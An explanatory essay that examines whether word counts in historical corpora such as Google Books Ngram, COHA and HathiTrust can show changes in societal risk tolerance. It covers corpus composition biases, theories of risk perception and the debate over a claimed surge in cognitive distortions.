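# What historical text corpora can and cannot reveal about societal risk tolerance

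## The claim, the text collections and the meaning of risk tolerance

A historical text corpus is a collection of dated writing that researchers assemble so they can search it and count its words and phrases. The best known is the corpus behind the Google Books Ngram Viewer, a free website that charts how often a word or phrase appears each year in millions of scanned books. Linguists use such corpora to follow changes in grammar and vocabulary. Psychologists, economists and journalists also use them as evidence about attitudes in periods with patchy survey data or none. One such attitude is risk tolerance, the willingness to accept a given chance of harm in return for a given benefit. Some writers on technology and economic growth believe that Western societies are less tolerant of risk than they were in the middle of the twentieth century, and they use word counts as part of their evidence.

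John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times put that case to a wide audience in a January 2024 column, *Is the west talking itself into decline?* He started from the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that a cultural change prepared the way for the industrial revolution, as thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton spread the belief that science and experiment could improve human life. Four economists had just reported support for this idea from the vocabulary of English books printed between 1500 and 1900. Burn-Murdoch applied their approach to Google's data and added Spain, which competed with Britain economically well into the seventeenth century and then fell behind. He reported that talk of progress rose sharply in British books about two centuries before it did in Spanish ones, and that in both countries the language changed before growth accelerated.

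He then extended the analysis to the present and found that terms to do with progress, improvement and the future have become about 25 per cent less common since the 1960s, while terms to do with threats, risks and worries have become several times more common. Economic growth slowed over the same period. Burn-Murdoch interpreted these trends as a shift from a culture of progress towards "one of caution, worry and risk-aversion", and suggested that the rise in cautious language may itself be holding back growth. He rejected the argument that a little more caution might be healthy, citing modern medicine, longer lives and cheap renewable energy as results of the drive for progress.

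The two headline figures are hard to compare because one is a percentage fall and the other a multiple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress words fell from 4,000 per million words in 1965 to 3,000 today, while risk words rose from 100 to 400. Progress words would have fallen by only a quarter while risk words quadrupled, but the fall of 1,000 words per million would be more than three times the rise of 300. Burn-Murdoch does not give starting frequencies or list the words in either group in the text of the column, so readers cannot work out from it how big either change was in absolute terms.

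### How a relative frequency works

Both figures describe changes in relative frequency: the number of times a word occurs in the corpus in a given year, divided by all the words in the corpus for that year. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books*, the paper that introduced Google's corpus, give the word "slavery" in 1861 as an example. It occurs 21,460 times, and the corpus has 386,434,758 words from that year:

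21,460 ÷ 386,434,758 ≈ 0.0000555

That is about 56 occurrences per million words, or one word in every 18,000.

The division matters because the corpus contains far more words from later years. Michel and colleagues count 60 million words from 1800, 1.4 billion from 1900 and 8 billion from 2000. A word that occurred 140,000 times in 1900 and 600,000 times in 2000 would appear more than four times as often, but its relative frequency would fall by 25 per cent, from 100 per million to 75 per million. Relative frequency is a word's share of everything printed in the corpus, so it falls whenever the total grows faster than the word's own count. The line for progress on the chart can therefore fall even when people are writing more about progress than ever.

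A few conventions of the Ngram Viewer affect how its charts look. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so "risk" is a 1-gram and "take a risk" is a 3-gram. Google divides a phrase's count by the total number of n-grams of the same length. Searches are case-sensitive by default, so a search for "risk" misses "Risk" at the start of a sentence. Google leaves out any n-gram that occurs in fewer than 40 books, so a flat line at zero can mean that a phrase is either rare or absent. The viewer can also smooth its curves by averaging neighbouring years. With a smoothing of 10, each point is the mean of 21 years, which can hide a short burst of interest after an accident.

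### Google Books

Michel and colleagues built the first edition, dated 2009, from Google's project to scan the world's books. Most of the volumes came from more than 40 university libraries, and others came from publishers. They kept 5,195,769 of the more than 15 million digitized books, selecting those with good enough scans and catalogue records. They estimated that this was about 4 per cent of all books ever published. The selected books contained over 500 billion words, including 361 billion in English and 45 billion in Spanish. They excluded periodicals, such as newspapers and magazines, and Google still excludes serials.

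The 2012 edition grew to about 8 million books, or 6 per cent of all those published, according to *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (Younes and Reips, 2019). *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution* (Solovyev, 2024) reports that the 2019 edition contains more than 2 trillion words in English alone and spans 1470 to 2019. In July 2024 Google added a newer dataset, which runs to 2022, and removed the older editions from the viewer's menu, though users can still reach them by typing an edition's code after the search term. Google now updates the corpus quarterly and warns that charts may change as a result. Burn-Murdoch's column came out six months before the July 2024 change, so anyone who repeats his searches on the default setting today is searching a different set of books.

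The newest data also come with less detail. In January 2025, a developer removed the option to return raw counts from a package that fetches Ngram data in the statistics language R, noting in the change log that Google provides no data for that option (R-universe, 2025). From a percentage alone, a researcher cannot tell whether a change in the curve reflects fifty occurrences or fifty thousand.

Users have never been able to see which books the corpus contains, because Google releases no list of titles, authors or subjects and, for copyright reasons, releases tables of n-grams instead of the texts. Richter, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on information requirements on the Google Books Ngram Corpus*, reviewed 69 articles that use or discuss the data and still describe its exact composition as unknown. Composition here means the shares of different kinds of text, such as science,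 fiction and law, in a given year. Google offers separate corpora for American English, British English and English-language fiction, and the 2009 release included a sample of at most about 6,000 books a year. That sample evens out the number of books per year, but Google drew it to reflect the subjects published in each year, so it has more computer books in 2000 than in 1980.

In a prominent use of the corpus, Michel and colleagues tracked the names of people blacklisted by the Nazi regime and found that they became rarer in German books, by 56 per cent for artists and 76 per cent for philosophers. They interpreted the declines as evidence of censorship. Koplenig (2015), in *The Impact of Lacking Metadata*, examined the make-up of the German corpus in those years and concluded that, without proper information about the texts, it is unclear whether the results reflect censorship at all.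 He recommends restricting such findings to change "as it is represented in the Google Ngram data". The censorship is well documented, but its effect still could not be isolated in the corpus. Identifying the cause of a slow change in the vocabulary of risk is harder, because there is no comparable historical record to draw on.

A more basic weakness of the comparison between Britain and Spain is the small number of early books. Michel and colleagues had only a few books per year for the first decades after 1500, and Younes and Reips consider the corpus large enough for scientific use only from about 1800. If the British upturn in Google's data began in the early seventeenth century, as it did in the economists' study, it falls well within the period when a few titles can change the measured trend. I would put much less weight on a two-century lead measured this way than on the trends since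 the 1960s, for which there is at least enough text.

### Smaller and more open collections

The compilers of the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), by contrast, balance it by genre, keeping each main genre's share of the text about the same from decade to decade. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, it has about 475 million words in more than 100,000 texts, covering the 1820s to the 2010s. Users can download the texts and a list of them. The most recent listed revision, from 2021, added the 2010s and film and television dialogue, removed duplicates and corrected some dates.

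Its word totals make it possible to check how even the balance is over the period that Burn-Murdoch wrote about:

| Kind of text | Share of words, 1960s | Share of words, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 40% | 43% |
| Film and television | 17% | 14% |
| Popular magazines | 20% | 21% |
| Newspapers | 12% | 13% |
| Non-fiction books | 11% | 9% |

That balance is steady enough that shifts between these categories could hardly explain a several-fold rise in risk words. The balance varies more over the longer run. Non-fiction books made up 21 per cent of the words in the 1820s, and there are no newspapers from before the 1860s.

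Balancing COHA limited its size. It has 29 million words for the 1960s, so a word with a frequency of 20 per million appears about 580 times in that decade, and a phrase with a frequency of one per million about 29 times. Single words like "danger" are therefore easy to follow, but phrases that express an attitude more directly, such as "worth the risk", may be too rare to chart. COHA also contains only American texts, so it cannot settle a claim about the West as a whole.

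HathiTrust, a digital library that grew out of a partnership between Google and major research libraries, is closer to Google Books in scale. It holds roughly 19 million volumes, according to NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Mazières and Poibeau report in *MajinBook* (2025) that about 55 per cent of its items are in English, followed by German and French. They warn that the collection favours what large research universities chose to buy. Its advantage for testing a word trend is that each volume has a catalogue record, so a researcher can separate a medical textbook from a novel.

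Access to the texts is difficult and has become harder this year. Researchers could analyse books still in copyright only inside a "data capsule", a secure computing environment at the HathiTrust Research Center. The *2026 HTRC Transition Guide* gives 30 September 2026 as the last day for the capsules and the centre's other analysis tools, although Bookworm, which charts word frequencies in the collection, continues at the University of Illinois. HathiTrust decided to stop funding the centre at the end of 2026 and put the money into new programmes, but says it aims to keep the collection open to analysis in some form. The Mellon Foundation's grant is meant to help with that. Authors Alliance (2026), one of the partners, says that Northeastern University will develop new tools for searching and mining the texts. For now, the loss of access mainly affects the years in dispute, because most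 books published since the 1960s are still in copyright.

Google's corpus has no newspapers, where public arguments over a reactor or a vaccine tend to appear well before they reach books. COHA has about 45 million words of newspaper text across all decades. Dedicated archives, such as the Library of Congress's Chronicling America and the commercial British Newspaper Archive, hold far more, but the titles that survive and the ones libraries chose to scan differ from decade to decade.

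### What risk tolerance is, and what it is not

Burn-Murdoch's phrase "caution, worry and risk-aversion" combines attitudes that can change independently. Worry is a response to a perceived danger. Risk aversion, or low risk tolerance, is a reluctance to accept a danger of a given size. The two can differ widely, as they do with nuclear power.

Suppose a company proposes a reactor outside a town. One resident, Anna, puts the chance of a serious accident over the plant's lifetime at 1 in 1,000. That alarms her, but she would accept a chance as high as 1 in 100 in return for jobs and a secure electricity supply. Her neighbour Ben puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and would accept no more than 1 in a million for the same benefits. Anna therefore supports the plant and Ben opposes it, even though she thinks it is a hundred times more dangerous than he does. Their estimates are their perceived risks,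 meaning how likely (and, in a fuller version, how severe) they believe the harm to be. The highest chance each would accept expresses their risk tolerance.

The same thing can be put as a condition. A person accepts a technology when

p ≤ t(b)

where p is the probability of harm that the person perceives, b is the benefit they expect, and t(b) is the highest probability they would accept for that benefit. Opposition to nuclear power can therefore grow because people come to think accidents more likely, which raises p. It can grow because gas or wind power gets cheaper and a reactor has less to offer, which lowers b. Or people may become unwilling to run a risk that they would once have run for the same reward, so that t(b) falls for any given b. This last change is a decline in risk tolerance. The other two can happen in a society whose tolerance has not moved at all.

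Attention, by contrast, is how much a society writes or talks about a subject, whatever its attitude to it. Of these concepts, attention is the one that a word's relative frequency comes closest to measuring. Solovyev cites a study by Zięba in which the word "family" became more frequent while the number of divorces also rose. The word count indicated more talk about families but did not measure how many stayed together. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, engineers, campaigners, doctors and defenders of the industry all had reason to write about nuclear risk. A book arguing that the public exaggerates the danger and a book demanding that every reactor close both add to the frequency of "risk" each time they use the word.

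Support for regulation does not follow from risk tolerance either. Anna may want strict inspections because she accepts the plant only as long as the chance of an accident stays below 1 in 100. Ben may oppose a new licensing law because he thinks it would help the company build. A third resident might share Anna's estimate and ceiling but still vote against a nuclear regulator because he expects the industry to capture it. Their views on regulation depend on what they think a particular rule would do and whether they trust the people enforcing it.

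## What has to hold for a word count to show risk tolerance

Using a chart of the word "risk" as evidence of risk tolerance means assuming that the count reflects the words in the scanned books and that those books reflect what publishers printed. It also means assuming that publishers printed a fair sample of what people wrote, that people wrote what they thought, and that writers thought much as the public did. The last assumption is that the public's thoughts about danger show how much danger people would accept.

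Most of these links can be imperfect and still support a claim about change over time. If publishers turned down half of all writing about risk in both 1965 and 2005, the loss cancels out when a researcher compares the two years. The comparison becomes unreliable when the distortion changes over the period.

### Where the chain can break

The count can be inaccurate if the software misreads older type, a catalogue gives the wrong year, or the researcher's word list favours the vocabulary of one period. A list that includes "risk" but not "peril" will undercount references to danger in nineteenth-century texts.

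The books that libraries keep can become less representative of the books that publishers print. If university libraries bought a growing proportion of medical and engineering titles after 1960, "risk" would become more frequent in the scans even if each kind of book used the word as often as before. Publishers are also selective. Most letters, sermons and spoken arguments never reach print, and a boom in guides to healthy living can mean that publishers found a market for worries people had always had.

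Authors also write about risk for reasons unrelated to their own fears. A drug company lists side effects because the law requires it, and a scientist applying for a grant stresses the danger that the research might avert. When laws require more warnings, more are printed even if the people who write them are no more afraid.

Even sincere authors may not resemble the public. They are a small and unusually educated group, and relative word frequency weights each book by its length, regardless of sales. A bestseller counts as much as an equally long monograph read by a few hundred specialists. If academics grew more anxious about technology while truck drivers did not, word frequencies would reflect the academics' anxiety.

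Even a perfect record of what the public thinks would not be enough to show what risks it would accept. Opposition to nuclear power grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, although Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) observe in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone. The growing opposition could reflect higher perceived risk or lost trust in the operators, with no change in tolerance.

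If each of the six links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. Real links are not independent, so the figure only illustrates how an argument can be weak even when each step looks plausible. If any link fails, the word count is not evidence that tolerance changed or that it stayed the same.

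### Three numbers behind one frequency

Even if every link up to the count held perfectly, a rise in risk words could have several causes. A simple identity separates them:

F = H × A × w

F is the number of risk words per million words of text. H is the number of hazards that writers recognize, A is the average number of references to each hazard per million words, and w is the chance that a reference includes a word on the researcher's list. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show why F changed, but it does show how different histories can produce the same curve. The numbers below are invented, and the only word on the list is "risk".

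| Year and circumstances | Hazards (H) | References to each (A) | Chance of using "risk" (w) | "Risk" per million words (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 50 | 20 | 5% | 50 |
| 2005: more hazards known, "risk" in fashion | 100 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 2005: same hazards, more protest about each | 50 | 80 | 5% | 200 |
| 2005: more ventures, more business writing about each | 100 | 40 | 5% | 200 |

The word "risk" could appear four times as often in 2005 as in 1965 whether risk tolerance fell, rose or stayed the same. *A brief history of risk* (Li, Hills and Hertwig, 2020) found an increase of about that size since the 1950s in Google's English books. If writers knew of twice as many hazards and were twice as likely to choose the word, its use would increase fourfold even if everyone were exactly as willing to run a given risk as in 1965. The same increase could instead come from more protest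 about the same hazards, which could reflect a fall in tolerance, or from more ventures, which could reflect a rise.

Research can increase the number of recognized hazards. Giddens (1999), in *Risk and Responsibility*, recalls that doctors once encouraged smoking as a way to relax. Cigarettes were just as deadly then, but few people had reason to write about the risk of lung cancer until there was evidence for it. New options add hazards too. Itzen and Müller (2016), in *Risk as a Category of Analysis for a Social History*, retell an example from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who regarded risks as consequences of decisions. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain did not result from a decision to go out without one. Once umbrellas exist, people risk getting wet if they leave home without one, or leaving it somewhere if they take it.

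Writers can become more likely to use "risk" because it replaces an older term. Li and colleagues found that "danger" and "fear" declined steadily over two centuries while "hazard" stayed rare and roughly stable. This is consistent with replacement but doesn't prove it, because writers may have used "danger" and "risk" for different things. A researcher can guard against the problem by counting all the competing words together. In the invented case with 100 known hazards and "risk" in fashion, the combined count only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000 per million words, while the count for "risk" alone quadruples.

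Risk tolerance is not a term in the identity. It can affect the count, mostly by changing how often people write about each hazard, but so can a court case, a new government agency or an anniversary. The three numbers also affect one another. A million words can cover only so many subjects, so when writers recognize twice as many hazards, they may write less about each one.

### Why bold societies may write more about risk

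The history of the word "risk" is a good reason to doubt that frequent use means timidity. Itzen and Müller tentatively trace it to merchants in fourteenth-century northern Italy who used it for uncertain commercial transactions. Giddens traces it to Western explorers sailing into unknown waters. Both accounts place the word's origin among people who deliberately took large risks.

In the United States, "risk" was still a technical term of marine insurance at the end of the eighteenth century, according to the historian Jonathan Levy. His *Risk as We Know It* defines it as the commodity that the two sides of an insurance contract bought and sold. The word spread in the nineteenth century along with life insurance, savings accounts and futures markets, as the Library of Congress (2025) recounts in *25 for 25, "Freaks of Fortune"*, a post about Levy's book. During the 1860s, the value of active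 life insurance policies in America grew from just over $100 million to more than $1 billion. Earlier generations had regarded disease and bad harvests as acts of God, which people had to endure rather than try to manage.

Insurance is ambiguous evidence of risk tolerance. People buy it to escape uncertainty, but it can also encourage them to take risks. A merchant who insures a ship doesn't want to lose it, but the policy may be what persuades him to send it around Cape Horn. Growth in the insurance trade is therefore compatible with more caution, more risk-taking, or both. Safety engineering has a similar effect. Itzen and Müller mention that better knowledge of how to build dikes can encourage people to settle on land that floods. A country that did this would produce many reports on flood risk while more of its people lived on flood-prone land.

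Levy quotes an 1871 poem in which Walt Whitman promises that "we will risk the ship, ourselves and all". A program that counts the word "risk" counts that line the same as a warning about asbestos. Giddens, in an interview with the website Edge, pointed out that writers on finance treat risk as something that generates wealth, while writers on ecology and health treat it as something to avoid. A rise in the word's overall frequency could come from either literature.

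### What the theories of risk predict

Social scientists have proposed several explanations for modern societies' preoccupation with risk. Most imply that people would write more about risk, but they differ on whether people have become less willing to accept it.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck introduced the idea of the "risk society" in 1986. In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) describes a society increasingly occupied with "debating, preventing and managing risks that it itself has produced", such as climate change. Nineteenth-century factory owners could insure against workplace accidents, but Beck argues that no insurer can compensate for irreversible climate change. He defines risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, and argues that people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act whether or not they live in an objectively safer world than their ancestors did.

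Giddens argues that a risk society is more preoccupied than earlier ones with the future and with controlling it, but not necessarily more dangerous. He told Edge that the notion of risk "has nothing to do with living in a risky world", since medieval life was more dangerous and people then had no such concept. He also thinks that governments may often need to be bold in supporting innovation. On his view, a society could talk about risk constantly and still take many risks.

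Word counts give these theories partial support. Li and colleagues sorted the words found near "risk" into topics, and diseases such as cancer and heart disease have been the most prominent since the 1970s. This fits Giddens's theory, which includes diet and smoking, better than Beck's, which is mainly about global catastrophe. One smaller topic contains the words "Ulrich", "Beck" and "modernity", so some recent writing about risk is about Beck's theory itself. Itzen and Müller report that several historians also dispute Beck's claim that societies began debating risk in this way only in the 1970s and 1980s.

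In *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people worry about some dangers and ignore others. The book starts from the premise that most people cannot be aware of most dangers at most times, according to its publisher, University of California Press. A review in The New York Review of Books retells their example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only three dangers to worry about and act on. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* explains that in cultural theory, which grew out of this work, people's perceptions of risk reflect and reinforce their commitment to a way of life. A change in what a society writes about might therefore mean that a different group now dominates publishing.

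The psychologist Paul Slovic studied how people judge hazardous activities by asking them directly, and his *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews such research. A central finding is that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want it regulated. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many at once. This helps explain why flying frightens people more than driving, which is more dangerous per mile. Dread can also make a society look less tolerant of risk over time when nobody's psychology has changed. If reactors and airliners replace coal smoke and runaway horses, the same people face more of the hazards they have always found hardest to accept.

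Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues tried to combine these approaches under the name "social amplification of risk". Scientists, journalists, activists and neighbours pass on information about a hazard, and each may strengthen or weaken parts of it. The public response then has further effects, such as new rules or falling sales, which can spread to other companies and technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25 per cent, and French producers lost business along with the Swiss. The process can also reduce public concern about a danger. Their examples from the 1980s include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were well documented but drew relatively little public interest.

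A plainer explanation from economists is that people buy more safety as they get richer, much as they buy more living space. Suppose a worker takes a dangerous job for an extra $1,000 a year and later, with three times the income, wants $3,000 for the same danger. The highest risk he would accept for $1,000 has fallen, so his tolerance really has declined. But this decline involves no loss of faith in progress, and growth causes the caution here, whereas Burn-Murdoch suggests that caution holds back growth. Official limits show how far the demand for safety can go. Econlib's encyclopedia article on risk traces the "one in a million" standard to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number essentially equivalent to zero. According to the article, each of us has about that chance of dying in any given hour.

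| Explanation | Pattern to expect in texts | What happens to tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk society | More writing about human-made hazards and control of the future | Could rise or fall |
| Cultural selection | Different groups write about different dangers | Varies by group and danger |
| Dread | More writing per death about uncontrollable, catastrophic hazards | Lower for those hazards, with no trend unless the mix changes |
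| Social amplification | Bursts after accidents, spreading to related technologies | May not change, if people only revise their estimates of the danger |
| Rising wealth | Gradual growth in writing about safety as incomes rise | Falls |

Word counts can separate some of these patterns. Dated newspaper text can show whether a word's use jumped after an accident or rose slowly with income. Comparing references per death across hazards can show whether writers concentrate on dreaded ones, and a corpus that identifies its authors or publishers can show whether rival groups fear different things. Li and colleagues' topics on HIV and AIDS count against the strongest version of cultural selection, in which actual harm hardly matters. Those topics appeared within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981, peaked around 1995, when deaths did, and faded after 2000.

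Other explanations are much harder to tell apart. Incomes and human-made hazards both grew after 1950, so a steady rise in risk words fits the economists' and the sociologists' explanations equally well. Heavy coverage of nuclear power could reflect dread or a culture suspicious of large corporations. No word count can distinguish a rise in perceived risk from a fall in tolerance.

### Does writing about worries create them?

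Burn-Murdoch's suggestion that cautious language may itself hold back growth holds only if reading about worries makes people more worried. Some evidence supports this. Kasperson and colleagues argue that a large volume of information can amplify a risk even when the coverage is balanced, because reassurance may not undo the effect of a frightening message. They also cite research showing that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much media coverage each cause receives.

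Experiments suggest that retelling alone could cause this. In *Bad news has wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass a balanced argument about nuclear power from person to person. As Li and colleagues describe the results, the benefits dropped out along the way and the drawbacks took up more and more of the message.

This is good evidence about how messages change, but it falls well short of explaining a trend over sixty years. People presumably preferred bad news in 1900 too, and a constant bias cannot produce a change on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that the growth of communication amplified the effect, though they offer the whole mechanism only as a possibility. But bad news would have to spread faster than everything else to raise a relative frequency.

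A correlation between coverage and worry does not show that coverage causes worry. Editors print what anxious readers want to read about, and an accident can both alarm the public and fill the newspapers. Critics have also asked what social amplification is supposed to amplify. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the question of whether the coverage has become disproportionate to the risk or the risk itself has grown. The coverage would be to blame only in the first case.

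The long record fits poorly with the simple claim that printed worry breeds more worry without limit. Writing about AIDS faded as treatment improved, and extensive documentation of the harm from smoking did not by itself produce proportionate alarm. The choice of words also matters. Using "danger" and "fear" to measure printed worry would suggest that it has been falling for two hundred years and, by the same claim, that books have been making their readers calmer.

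Warnings can also reduce the harm they describe. Giddens imagines a government whose warnings about unsafe sex work so well that AIDS spreads much less than experts predicted, and people then accuse the government of scaremongering. In a corpus, this would look like a lot of writing about a modest danger.

A fair test would compare places that face the same hazard but receive different amounts of coverage for an unrelated reason, such as a newspaper strike. It would survey residents before and after, with separate questions about perceived risk and risk tolerance, because coverage might change perceived risk without changing risk tolerance.

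## Checking what the collection contains: science, fiction and reprints

A growing share of medical textbooks could by itself raise the frequency of "risk". Google publishes no list of the books in its corpus, so researchers have to infer the mix of subjects from the vocabulary. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) did this for English books from 1800 to 2000 in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*. They concluded that scientific writing took up a growing part of the corpus during the twentieth century, and that their findings "call into question the vast majority of existing claims" drawn from it.

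### One copy of each book

One of their criticisms would apply even if the mix of subjects had never changed. Google Books resembles a library that owns one copy of each title, apart from new editions and reprints, so its word counts don't reflect how many people read each book. Their example is Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*. The name first appears in Google's English fiction in the mid-1950s and then becomes less common, with a few spikes, although Tolkien's novel gained new readers for decades.

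The same feature gives extra weight to authors who write a lot. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the 2012 edition of Google's English fiction, "Lanny" occurs more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War. One novelist could make the name this frequent because almost nobody else used it. No single author could much change the frequency of a word as common as "risk", but a few prolific ones could create a trend in a rare phrase such as "worth the risk".

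### Finding the words that changed most

Researchers who choose words in advance may choose ones that suit their argument. Pechenick and colleagues instead calculated which words contributed most to the difference between any two decades. They measured that difference using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which expresses how far apart two sets of proportions are.

They first worked out each word's share of all the words in a year and averaged those shares over each decade. Call a word's share p in the earlier decade and q in the later one, and let m be the average of the two. The word's contribution to the difference between the decades is

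½ × [p × log₂(p/m) + q × log₂(q/m)]

The divergence is the sum of these contributions over all words, measured in bits. It is 0 if each word has the same frequency in both decades and 1 if the decades have no words in common. If all words within each decade were equally frequent and new ones replaced a tenth of them, the divergence would be 0.1.

A word's contribution depends on how common it is and how much its share changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "risk" rose from 50 to 200 per million words while "the" fell from 60,000 to 57,000. "Risk" would contribute about 35 millionths of a bit and "the" about 28 millionths. A fourfold rise in a fairly uncommon word would count for only slightly more than a 5 per cent fall in a very common one.

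Pechenick and colleagues ranked the 60 terms that contributed most to the change between each of the 190 pairs of decades, in both the 2009 and 2012 editions of general English and English fiction. The method detects real events. "War", "Hitler" and "Nazi" are among the terms that changed most in general English between the 1930s and the 1940s. But the top ten are all mentions of particular years, from 1938 to 1947.

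### Science in the general corpus, medicine in the fiction

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two biggest changes in general English were large increases in opening and closing parentheses. Of the top 30 changes, 19 were increases in mentions of years between 1968 and 1980. "Computer", "model", "data", "percent" and "technology" also rose. So did "et" and "al", which academics use to shorten lists of authors. We would expect these changes if the corpus contained more and more writing with citations in the form "(Smith et al., 1975)".

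Capital letters provide another clue. Writers capitalize "figure" mostly when they refer to a numbered diagram, and use lowercase when they mean a number or the shape of a person. In both editions of general English, "Figure" became more common than "figure" during the 1960s, around when Burn-Murdoch's trends begin.

Some of these changes could have happened even if science's share of the corpus had not grown. If scientists switched from footnotes to citations in parentheses, parentheses would become more common even if libraries bought the same books. "Computer" became more common partly because there were more computers. Pechenick and colleagues' comparison with the 2012 fiction collection rules out the idea that all writing was becoming more technical, because most technical terms stayed rare in fiction and showed little trend. The comparison cannot distinguish an increase in scientific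 books from a change in how scientists write, and Pechenick and colleagues do not estimate what share of the corpus is science. They also attribute much of the technical vocabulary to journals, which Google says it leaves out. That vocabulary might come from conference proceedings, or from bound journals that a library had catalogued as books.

Michel and colleagues noticed that mentions of any given year fade faster than they used to, and interpreted this as society forgetting its past more quickly. The peak in mentions of each year also gets higher over time in general English, but not in the 2012 fiction collection. Pechenick and colleagues think the pattern comes from scientists, who in a fast-growing field mostly cite recent work. Inferring risk tolerance from how often "risk" appears is the same kind of argument, and the same growth in scientific writing could undermine it.

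The fiction collection in the 2009 edition also contains medical writing, so switching to it does not solve the problem. "Patients" shows the thirteenth-largest change there between the 1950s and the 1980s, and "drug", "response" and "therapy" are also in the top 60. In general English, "patients" is not in the top 60. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that the fiction collection contained so much medical literature that researchers should not treat it as fiction. Anyone who used it to check whether "risk" had spread beyond medicine would still have been including medical texts.

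The 2012 fiction collection is much smaller than its predecessor, although general English grew slightly between the two editions, which suggests that Google filtered fiction more strictly. Its largest changes between the 1950s and the 1980s are fewer semicolons, more contractions, more swearing and more use of "she" and "her", as a reader of novels might expect. Mentions of years contribute little to the change. For these reasons it was the only one of the four collections that Pechenick and colleagues trusted, and they advised researchers to use it alone or correct for the biases in general English. Their follow-up, *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015), is a study of English fiction.

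Some researchers have had good reasons not to follow this advice. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) uses general English to study how irregular verbs evolve. It argues that even if scientists prefer regular or irregular forms, their preference is unlikely to depend on how a verb sounds, the feature being compared. The larger corpus also reduces random error. This defence works because the bias has no obvious connection with the question, but it doesn't apply to "risk", a word medical researchers use all the time.

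### How much a change in the mix can explain

The size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. If science makes up a share s of the corpus, uses a word at a rate a, and all other writing uses it at a rate b, the word's overall frequency is

F = s × a + (1 − s) × b

In an invented example, scientific books use "risk" 200 times per million words and other books use it 30 times. If science makes up 10 per cent of the corpus, the overall frequency is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 30, or 47 per million. If science's share grows to 50 per cent, the frequency rises to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 30, or 115 per million. The word becomes nearly two and a half times as common in the corpus, even though its frequency within each group of books has not changed.

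Li and colleagues, however, found an increase of about fourfold since the 1950s. For the same shift in the mix to produce that on its own, science would have to use "risk" 31 times as often as other writing does. This comes from calling the ratio k and solving

(0.5k + 0.5) ÷ (0.1k + 0.9) = 4

Even if only scientists used the word, its frequency could rise at most fivefold, because science's share of the collection rises fivefold.

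The answer is sensitive to the starting share. If science had grown from 5 per cent instead of 10, it would need to use the word only 11 times as often. A gap that large would not be surprising between epidemiology and poetry. The mix could explain part of the increase with a much smaller gap. In the first example, the changing mix accounts for a factor of about 2.4, so use of the word within each kind of writing would need to rise only by a factor of about 1.6 to make the total increase fourfold. "Risk" has also become more common in one genre-balanced corpus, which avoids most of this problem, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

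### The dispute over "cognitive distortions"

It can be hard to settle whether a trend comes from the mix of books, as a 2021 argument about depression shows. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) asked whether societies can become more depressed. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought that psychologists associate with depression and anxiety, such as expecting disaster or labelling oneself harshly. A panel of specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy drew up 241 short English phrases meant to mark such thinking, including "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "still feels". The researchers counted each phrase regardless of what followed it, so "I am a lady" scored the same as "I am a loser". Earlier research had found that people with depression use the phrases more often.

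Bollen and colleagues tracked the phrases and their Spanish and German translations through more than 14 million books in the 2019 edition of Google's collection. In American books, the phrases' frequency fell for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then rose faster and faster, passing its levels during the Great Depression and both world wars. The rise began in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German. The German frequency also peaked around the two world wars, and Bollen and colleagues took these peaks as a sign that the phrases respond to real distress.

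They knew that scientific writing had grown. They reasoned that this growth would have made phrases like "I am a" rarer, because technical books seldom contain them, but the phrases became more common. This argument assumes that technical writing kept growing to the end of the period.

*Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) argues that the surge reflects a shift towards fiction in the Google Books corpus after 2000, since characters in novels often talk about themselves and guess what others think. The paper shows that the more characteristic a word was of fiction, the more its frequency tended to rise. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) recounts an earlier version of the argument that Schmidt posted on Twitter, with examples such as "toes" and "hair", which have no clear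 connection to mental health. Schmidt also pointed out that Google scanned most of the older books in libraries but obtained newer ones through agreements with publishers.

Bollen and colleagues replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021). They accepted that fiction had grown and that their phrases are about 43 per cent more common in fiction than in English overall. But they calculated that this would raise the frequency of the phrases by only 16 per cent between 1980 and 2019, much less than the increase they had observed. They also pointed out that the phrases had risen well above their null model, a baseline of 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases that shows how phrases unrelated to depression behaved over the same period. When they subtracted the counts for Google's fiction collection from those for general English and repeated the analysis, the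 curve hardly changed.

The best evidence in the reply comes from subtracting the novels that Google labels as fiction. If those novels had caused the surge, most of it should have disappeared without them.

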